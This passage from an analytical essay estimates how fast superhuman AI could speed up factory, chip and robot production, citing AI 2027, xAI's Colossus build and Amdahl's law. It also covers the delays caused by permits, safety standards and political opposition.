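| *AI 2027* | About 5 times | Converting factories, compared with the Second World War |
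| Todd | 2–10 times | Scaling up robot production, compared with the fastest past growth |
| Forethought | 2–4 times | Output from the same factories and machines |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* | About 3 times | Getting newly installed equipment to work properly |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* | None | Machines replace workers but methods stay the same |
| Denain and Rivière | None | Human engineers and managers run everything |

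Converting a plant five times faster means it makes its first robot sooner, but doesn't change how many robots it makes in a year. Davidson and Hadshar's factor raises yearly output once the plant is open. Binder expects a fully automated economy to double roughly every year even without either gain, so his case for fast growth doesn't depend on superhuman engineering.

His figures also suggest that Davidson and Hadshar's factor is high. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he cites official American data showing that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry makes about 50% more from the same inputs than an average plant. Only about a third of that gap comes from things AI could supply, such as better management and research. By his method, AI would raise an average manufacturer's output by roughly 12%. Davidson and Hadshar have superhuman managers in mind, so AI might outperform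 the best human-run plants, but it would have to do so by a wide margin to double or quadruple output.

### The case for a large speedup

Kokotajlo and his colleagues call their fivefold figure a "reasonable guess" and say they are very uncertain about it. In *AI 2027*, almost a million superintelligences manage every worker and supplier, which would save the many hours crews normally spend waiting for parts or decisions. In the same month of the scenario, AI speeds up AI research 200-fold, so even these forecasters expect a speedup in factories only one-fortieth as large.

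Kokotajlo went further in a comment on the LessWrong copy of Todd's post. He argued that a superintelligence would need less hands-on experience than people do. Some companies already build much faster than their rivals, and he expected superintelligence to beat the fastest of them by an even wider margin. He guessed that it could reach annual production of a billion robots within about a year, compared with five years for people.

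Output would have to double about every three weeks, starting from 10,000 robots a year. Retooling a single American car plant takes six to ten months, so thousands of plants and their suppliers would have to convert at once, in far less time. His estimate that people would need five years was also too short. At the wartime growth rates he cited, people would need fourteen or fifteen years, and a fivefold speedup would cut that to about three.

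### What xAI built in 122 days

Kokotajlo and his colleagues give the example of Colossus, a data centre in Memphis that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, opened in 2024. They cite a remark by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that Musk had built it in about a tenth of the usual time, though they take this "with a massive grain of salt".

xAI has said that it built the first major system in about 122 days and doubled it in roughly 92 more, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. But it didn't put up the building, which had been an Electrolux appliance factory, as Fortune (2024) reported. The newsletter article *The Factory That Changed Everything* gives a longer timeline, and *xAI's Colossus Cluster* gives the opening date.

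| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | A company called Phoenix LLC buys the factory for $35 million |
| June 2024 | The public first hears of the project |
| July 2024 | The first chips come online, and the city utility agrees to raise the site's supply from 8 to 50 megawatts |
| August 2024 | xAI completes a substation after 97 days of work |
| November 2024 | The regional power authority approves 150 megawatts |

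City officials estimated that Colossus would need up to 150 megawatts, so xAI brought in gas turbines to supply the power it lacked. The 122-day build time also excludes the time Nvidia and its suppliers spent making the chips.

SemiAnalysis estimated that other large clusters took around 15 months, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. xAI's 122 days is almost four times as fast. Counting from when Phoenix bought the factory, xAI took about seven months, which is twice as fast. Extending the count to when the grid connection was approved reduces the advantage to about 1.4 times. The 15 months may not cover the same steps, but none of these comparisons shows a speedup close to tenfold.

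xAI's next site, Colossus 2, was slower than early reports suggested it could be. Bisnow described a gigawatt as possible about nine months into the project. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to February 2025 and puts the site at 946 megawatts in mid-2026, about sixteen months later. xAI again started from an existing building, and it put its turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner.

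Musk's company evidently built quickly, but much of its advantage came from avoiding slow steps by reusing a building and generating its own power. AI managers could copy those choices only while there are empty factories and spare turbines to buy. If a whole industry were trying to double, its companies couldn't all get to the front of the queue for turbines.

### Steps that can't be shortened

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and a share *p* of it can't be shortened. If engineers do everything else *s* times faster, the project takes *p* + (1 − *p*) ÷ *s*, so

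speedup = 1 ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) ÷ *s*)

As *s* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1 ÷ *p*. If a quarter of the time is fixed, the project can't go more than four times faster, however clever the engineers are. Programmers call this Amdahl's law.

The table applies it to an imaginary factory that takes two years. The durations are invented, and the steps follow one another.

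| Step | Months with human engineers | Months that can't be shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Design, planning and purchasing | 6 | 0 |
| Building work | 5 | 1 |
| Concrete curing | 1 | 1 |
| Making and delivering machine tools | 6 | 2 |
| Shipping | 1 | 0.5 |
| Installation | 2 | 0.5 |
| Testing and qualifying the line | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **24** | **6** |

If AI did everything else five times faster, the factory would take 6 + 18 ÷ 5 = 9.6 months to build instead of 24, a 2.5-fold speedup. If it did everything else a hundred times faster, the factory would still take more than six months. A fivefold speedup of the whole project would require the fixed steps to take less than five months.

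If suppliers make and ship the tools while crews put up the building, the human-run project takes 18 months and the fixed steps take four, so the maximum speedup rises from 4 times to 4.5 times.

The same arithmetic weakens Kokotajlo's comparison with the fastest firms. A firm that built this factory in 12 months instead of 24 would be twice as fast as its rivals, but six of its 12 months would be fixed. Superintelligence could then be at most twice as fast as that firm, because only the other six months could be shortened.

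The speedup also depends on how fast builders already are. Tesla's Shanghai plant was built in eight months, and a Western builder who matched that instead of taking the usual two years would be three times as fast without any AI. Superhuman engineers would have much less time left to save in China.

The weak point of this argument is that engineers can sometimes change *p*. They can avoid waiting for concrete by moving into an existing building, as xAI did. Tool delivery times are also partly due to queues. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but customers may wait years for one, so delivery times would fall if suppliers added capacity. Binder's limits leave the two weeks that precast concrete needs to cure unchanged, but allow shipping to become 1.3 to 3 times faster and most production cycles three times faster.

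In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that roughly a thousandfold increase in research effort would produce more than a century of technological progress in ten years. They raise the requirement to ten-thousandfold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. This adjustment assumes that more thinking can always make up for physical delays, but it can't if part of the work takes a fixed amount of time.

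They give good reasons to expect fewer delays in research. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the most useful experiments, replace some with simulations, and run others in parallel. They also point out that overall progress depends on the average field, so rapid progress in mathematics could make up for slow drug trials. That doesn't apply to a factory, which can't open until its last essential machine arrives.

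### What AI has sped up so far

AI has already improved parts of hardware design. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and that Google had put the change into a forthcoming AI chip. AlphaEvolve also made one of the main calculations used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1% because the calculation was a small part of training. It reduced the time needed to tune such calculations from weeks of expert work to days of automated trials. Chip plants still had to manufacture the new circuit at the usual speed.

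It is harder to estimate a speedup from laboratory results. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed an automated laboratory through six rounds of experiments on more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. They compared the cost with earlier published work, so the result doesn't show how long human chemists would have needed with the same equipment.

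AI has taken over much more of the work in software. Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, but this doesn't show how much sooner their projects finish.

Software research suits AI unusually well because a program can run many versions of an experiment at once, score them automatically and delete the failures. Factory planning and control software should benefit in much the same way. But a construction crew pours a foundation once and has to dig it up if it cracks, and faster programming does little to shorten the months crews spend installing machines.

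### Chips as a hard case

Chip plants have more of these slow steps than almost any other factory. Capacity for the most advanced chips is growing by about 14% a year. An engineer who develops AI tools for a US chip plant estimates that if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed, that rate would rise to only 17 or 18% over the next two to three years.

In this estimate, the AI raises the growth rate of chip production by 20 to 30%, not the number of chips. After three years, the world would be making only about 8 to 11% more advanced chips than it would have without the AI.

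The engineer gives several reasons. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine costs about $300 million and takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation. A new process then needs one to two years of adjustment before enough of its chips work. Engineers have to run real wafers, find the defects and try again, and each run can take three months. A change at step 50 may cause a fault at step 350 that no simulation predicts. Capable humanoid robots would add little, because machines already do nearly everything except repairs, and people can learn entry-level technician jobs in eight to ten weeks.

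These delays are real, but the 20 to 30% figure can't be derived from them, and the engineer admits it is a guess. It looks too low for plants where yield, the share of chips that work, is poor. Raising yield from 70% to 90% would produce 29% more working chips from the same wafers, without any new lithography machines. A mature plant with high yield would gain much less. Manufacturers publish too little about yield to show how much AI has improved it so far.

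The adjustment period could shrink as well. One year allows about four successive three-month runs. Wafers spend much of each run waiting for a free machine, and plants already rush urgent batches through. If each run took one month, as Binder's threefold speedup would imply, and AI learned enough to need only two runs, the adjustment period would fall from a year to two months.

ASML is still a constraint. It could assemble more machines at once despite the long assembly time, but it would need more cleanrooms and many more precision mirrors, and its suppliers would have to expand first. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from a few dozen of these machines a year to more than 200 within two years. A small gain in new chip plants is plausible for the first two or three years after human-level AI, but it would be a poor basis for predicting the gain in ordinary factories, which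 can buy their equipment from many firms.

### Learning from fewer robots

AI might also learn more than people do from each robot it builds. Davidson and Hadshar give a range of one to five doublings of production to halve costs. In a discussion of their paper, Kokotajlo said he thought a superintelligence would need fewer doublings because it would need fewer experiments.

Davidson replied that better learning would give a one-time gain. An experience curve has the form

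*C* = *aN*^(−*b*)

where *C* is the cost of a robot, *N* is the number built so far, *a* sets the starting cost and *b* sets how quickly costs fall. If AI learns ten times as much from each robot, *N* becomes 10*N*, and every cost on the curve is divided by 10^*b*. Costs drop, but they don't fall any faster afterwards, because doubling production still only doubles experience.

If costs halve after every three doublings, *b* is one third and the one-time gain is about 2.2. If they halve after every doubling, the gain is ten. In Davidson's example, a robot industry that would have reached a one-month doubling time with 100 billion robots might instead reach it with 10 billion.

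Kokotajlo objected that skill should also change how quickly costs fall. He imagined ten-year-olds making robots with their wealthy parents' money, and doubted they would simply be ten times behind Tesla. Davidson agreed that the children would probably get stuck, and suggested that people might also get stuck where a superintelligence could keep improving. But he asked why AI's advantage should grow from tenfold to a thousandfold as production rose.

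Kokotajlo answered that this happens whenever an engineer gets something right the first time. Modern engineers can use physics and precise measurements to build a rope bridge that holds a hundred men, whereas an ancient culture might have needed to build a thousand failed bridges first. Davidson liked the example and conceded that a superintelligence might discover better ways to learn, much as people discovered the scientific method, and that its advantage could then reach ten-thousandfold. With *b* at one third, that would cut costs about 22-fold. If the gain arrived gradually, it would look like a steeper curve.

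The bridge example works because engineers already know how strong the rope is. Robot makers know less about how a new finger joint will wear after a year in a dusty factory, so even a superintelligence would need some tests. Kokotajlo read the paper as implying progress perhaps two to four times slower than in *AI 2027*, and Davidson thought their views on the overall pace were fairly close. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world* (2026), Davidson and MacAskill later discussed the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week.

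Faster learning would probably help most in the first few years, when robot designs are still changing. If AI engineers got a design nearly right before production began, they could avoid most production-line changes like those that delayed Ford's bombers at Willow Run. But they would still have to wait for somebody to build the machines that cut the robots' gears.

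## Permits, safety rules and political resistance

However fast the engineering is, building requires permission, and forecasters mostly make assumptions about how long that takes. In *AI 2027*, lightly regulated zones open within three months. In the transition model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, at most a year passes between paying for a plant and using it. Real permit times suggest that a year is reasonable for many factories but much too short for the mines, power plants and power lines that supply them.

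### Permits and grid connections

Tesla signed an agreement in July 2018 to build a car plant in Shanghai and began trial production there about fifteen months later. It announced a plant near Berlin in November 2019 and delivered the first cars 28 months later. German officials let Tesla build at its own risk under provisional permits, but hundreds of people objected, and final approval came less than three weeks before the first deliveries. Permits explain only part of the extra thirteen months, because the project also coincided with the pandemic and Tesla added a battery plant to its application, which required another round of consultation.

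Permit times for simple buildings differ little between countries. The World Bank used to measure how long a firm needed to get every permit and inspection for a standard warehouse. It dropped the series in 2021 after finding irregularities, including in some of China's data. The table compares the bank's 2020 figures with official and developers' figures for larger projects. The construction times for wind and solar are rough typical values.

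| Project | Time to get permission | Time to build |
|---|---|---|
| Standard warehouse | 81 days (US), 111 (China), 126 (Germany) | 30 weeks |
| US project needing a full federal environmental review | 3.5 years (median, 2010–2018) | Varies |
| Solar farm on open ground, EU | Up to 4.5 years | About 1 year |
| Onshore wind farm, EU | Up to 9 years | 1–2 years |
| SunZia power line, New Mexico to Arizona | About 17 years | About 3 years |

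Most private factories in the United States don't need a full federal review, but many power lines and mines do. S&P Global found that an American mine takes 29 years on average to go from discovery to production, though this includes exploration, raising money and waiting for better prices. The EU now sets a 27-month limit on permits for mines it considers strategic, but it hasn't yet shown that it can meet this limit.

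Power plants also have to wait for a grid connection. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American plants completed in 2023 typically took almost five years, including construction, to go from requesting a connection to selling electricity, compared with under two years for those completed in 2008. Fewer than one in five of the projects that applied between 2000 and 2018 were running by the end of 2023, so grid operators spend much of their time studying plants that nobody will build.

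China moves much faster, at least on power plants. Global Energy Monitor and the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air reported that many of the coal plants China approved in 2022 had gone from proposal to groundbreaking within months. In 2024 the country added about 277 gigawatts of solar capacity, more than the United States had installed in its history.

In Binder's model, energy output doubles about four years after full automation. That can't happen in a country where a new plant takes five years to connect to the grid, unless the government shortens the wait or builders avoid the grid, as xAI did with gas turbines. Human-level AI could run the grid studies and write an environmental assessment in hours, but a survey of nesting birds would still take a season. AI could also help any residents' group write a well-argued objection.

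### Robots that can fall over

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Standards like this often aren't law, but inspectors, insurers and customers use them to judge whether a workplace is safe. ISO 10218 has two parts, one for the robot and one for the finished installation around it, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). The 2025 revision took nearly eight years and was the first major one since 2011, according to Packaging World's *Top 10 Articles of 2025, #9*. The new version divides robots into two safety classes and adds a force test for one of them, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. It also adds cybersecurity requirements and includes rules for robots that share a workspace with people, which used to be in a separate document.

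The usual way to make a robot arm safe is to cut its power, but a two-legged robot that loses power can fall on someone. A study group at the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. Companies that use humanoids therefore have to accept for themselves the risk of injuries and damage from falls. According to AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026), the lack of standards is one of the most often mentioned barriers to using humanoids on a large scale.

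A new standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, should help. Drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so it should be ready around mid-2028. ISO lists it as a committee draft. It will apply only in workplaces closed to the public, and it doesn't cover hazards from working underground, in explosive atmospheres, at nuclear sites or with molten metal. Mines, chemical works and foundries, which are among the industries a self-reproducing economy needs most, will therefore need further rules.

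Firms can use humanoids without a dedicated safety standard, as BMW and others already do. They can also avoid much of the problem by choosing robots on stable wheeled bases. Safety rules should matter less once the workers have left, because a falling robot would no longer injure anyone. The rules will probably cause the most delay while people and robots work side by side.

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Manufacturers must show that a machine meets its safety requirements before they sell it, and some safety systems that keep learning will need approval from an outside body. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) asked for a delay to the regulation's cybersecurity requirements, warning that companies might interpret them differently. EUROGIP's *Machinery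 Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave the January 2027 date in August.

The rules for AI in these machines will take longer. A law that took effect in July 2026 moves these rules from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to add them. Robot makers could sell under the new regulation for a year and a half without knowing its final AI requirements. The Commission wants to spare them two overlapping assessments, which should save time later.

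China may be ahead on standards too. Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* describes it as the only country with a complete national standard for humanoids. That standard certifies the robot's intelligence, whereas North American practice is to certify the workplace, so a company selling in both markets would have to pass two different tests.

### Robotaxis and container ports

Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, but couldn't charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023. Regulation caused only part of this almost three-year gap, because San Francisco is harder to drive in and the final approval came about eight months after Waymo applied. The city's fire chief opposed the approval because robotaxis had got in the way of fire engines.

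General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, won permission on the same day. That October, one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A serious accident with a humanoid could set back other robot makers in a similar way, though voters may be less concerned about factory robots because they don't operate on public streets.

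Automation has taken much longer at container ports. Rotterdam opened the first automated container terminal in 1993, yet the dockworkers' contract for the US East and Gulf coasts bans fully automated equipment until at least September 2030. The International Longshoremen's Association kept the ban after a three-day strike in October 2024, and ports can add partly automated machines only on terms that protect jobs. Donald Trump, then president-elect, sided with the union and wrote that the savings from automation were nowhere near the harm to workers.

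The contract is only one reason American ports have automated so little. The West Coast union accepted automation in 2008, and only a few terminals there have adopted it since. The International Transport Forum found in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than others, so port operators had little to lose by accepting a ban. The owner of a factory that could run without paying wages would lose much more from a ban. Unlike a port, which can't move, a robot factory can also be built where no such contract exists.

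### Rivalry and restraint

Binder accepts that regulation will slow robots down but thinks stopping them would be very hard. Binder argues that if one American state bans them, the factories will be built in a neighboring state. If the United States holds back and China doesn't, China will end up with a far larger industrial base, because a two-year lead means four times the production when output doubles every year. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology.

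Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* describes how the leader in AI might dominate through economic growth alone, without breaking any international norm. In a January 2026 Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could achieve industrial dominance even if they lose the race to AGI. China's quick approvals for power plants make this plausible. But authoritarian governments also have to worry about unrest. In 2024, for example, taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned against Baidu's driverless cars.

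International rivalry is already leading the United States to loosen some rules. In 2024 Congress exempted many subsidised chip plants from federal environmental review. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) presents deregulation as part of a plan for American dominance in AI.

Governments often go further by creating special economic zones, which usually offer tax breaks, lighter regulation and help with infrastructure. According to *The Global Diffusion of Special Economic Zones* (Tang, 2023), the world has more than 5,000 zones, and about three-quarters of developing economies use them. Moberg (2015) notes that zones with some political autonomy can reform faster than the rest of the country. Allen and Ge (2026) found in *Fragmenting Commercial Governance* that African governments with weak institutions tend to build more zones, as a shortcut to rules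 that businesses can rely on.

Declaring a special economic zone is easier than making it work. *Doing Special Economic Zones right* (Alexianu, Saab et al., 2019) warns that China's success is unlikely to be repeated everywhere and points to several zones that have underperformed. The Center for Global Development describes zones as politically convenient and finds that countries often keep creating them after they have stopped delivering results. A government can waive permits inside a zone in a day, but the zone still needs a substation, and the power line may have to cross land outside it. The zones in *AI 2027* could plausibly be legal within three months, but they could be running that soon only on sites that already had power and buildings.

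Public opposition could also grow as AI becomes more powerful. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, predicts in *How I Approach AI Policy* that people will express their hostility to AI by opposing data centres, and that some states will introduce laws to restrict the centres. Robot factories would be just as visible, and people who lost their jobs to them might live nearby. Leicht, in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, thinks most observers underestimate how difficult the politics will become once AI matters to ordinary voters. Ball also told 80,000 Hours that connecting AI to physical systems will take considerable time, partly because companies replace equipment slowly.

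Countries sometimes give up a working technology while their rivals keep it. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023 as China was building dozens. Binder could fairly answer that robots would offer a much larger gain than reactors did. How much a cautious country would lose also depends on whether it could catch up later. RAND describes one view in which rivals erode an early lead by investing and imitating, and another in which AGI could let the leader entrench itself permanently. If the first view is right, a country that waits two years would lose much less than Binder's fourfold gap suggests.

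In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider regulation as one of nine objections to very fast growth. They don't find the objections decisive, but they leave the strength of the regulatory response as one of the main open questions. It seems to be a main open question for the lag too. Because the lag starts when AGI arrives, a few years of slow adoption could be most of it. Binder treats a delay of that length as negligible, but in comparison with the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

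The rivalry argument is strongest for the first country to automate fully, because only one government has to allow it. Even that country would depend on other countries for a while. If it bought lithography machines from the Netherlands and gearboxes from China, a restriction in either country could delay it.

### One delay or many

A permit delay does much more damage if it applies to every new plant than if it happens only once. Suppose an automated industry can grow at 0.6 a year. A single two-year delay at the start moves the whole curve back by two years. If every plant has to wait *τ* years, the rate at which new plants open depends on how large the industry was when firms applied:

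d*K*/d*t* = 0.6 × *K*(*t* − *τ*)

where *K* is the size of the industry. The table assumes that nobody applies before the clock starts.

| Permit delay | Growth after 5 years | Growth after 10 years | Eventual doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20-fold | 403-fold | 1.2 years |
| Two years, once | 6-fold | 122-fold | 1.2 years |
| Six months, for every plant | 9-fold | 92-fold | 1.5 years |
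| Two years, for every plant | 3-fold | 15-fold | 2.2 years |

If every new plant is delayed by two years, the industry after a decade is about an eighth of the size it would reach with a single two-year delay. Even a six-month delay for every plant slows growth more over ten years than a single two-year delay.

Firms could avoid much of the repeated delay by applying early. At this growth rate, though, the industry would more than triple during a two-year wait, so firms would have to apply for over three times as many plants as they could currently afford. Officials would find it hard to tell those applications from the speculative ones that already slow the grid queue. If a zone approved a whole site at once, firms would face the delay only once, as long as there was enough land and power for later plants.
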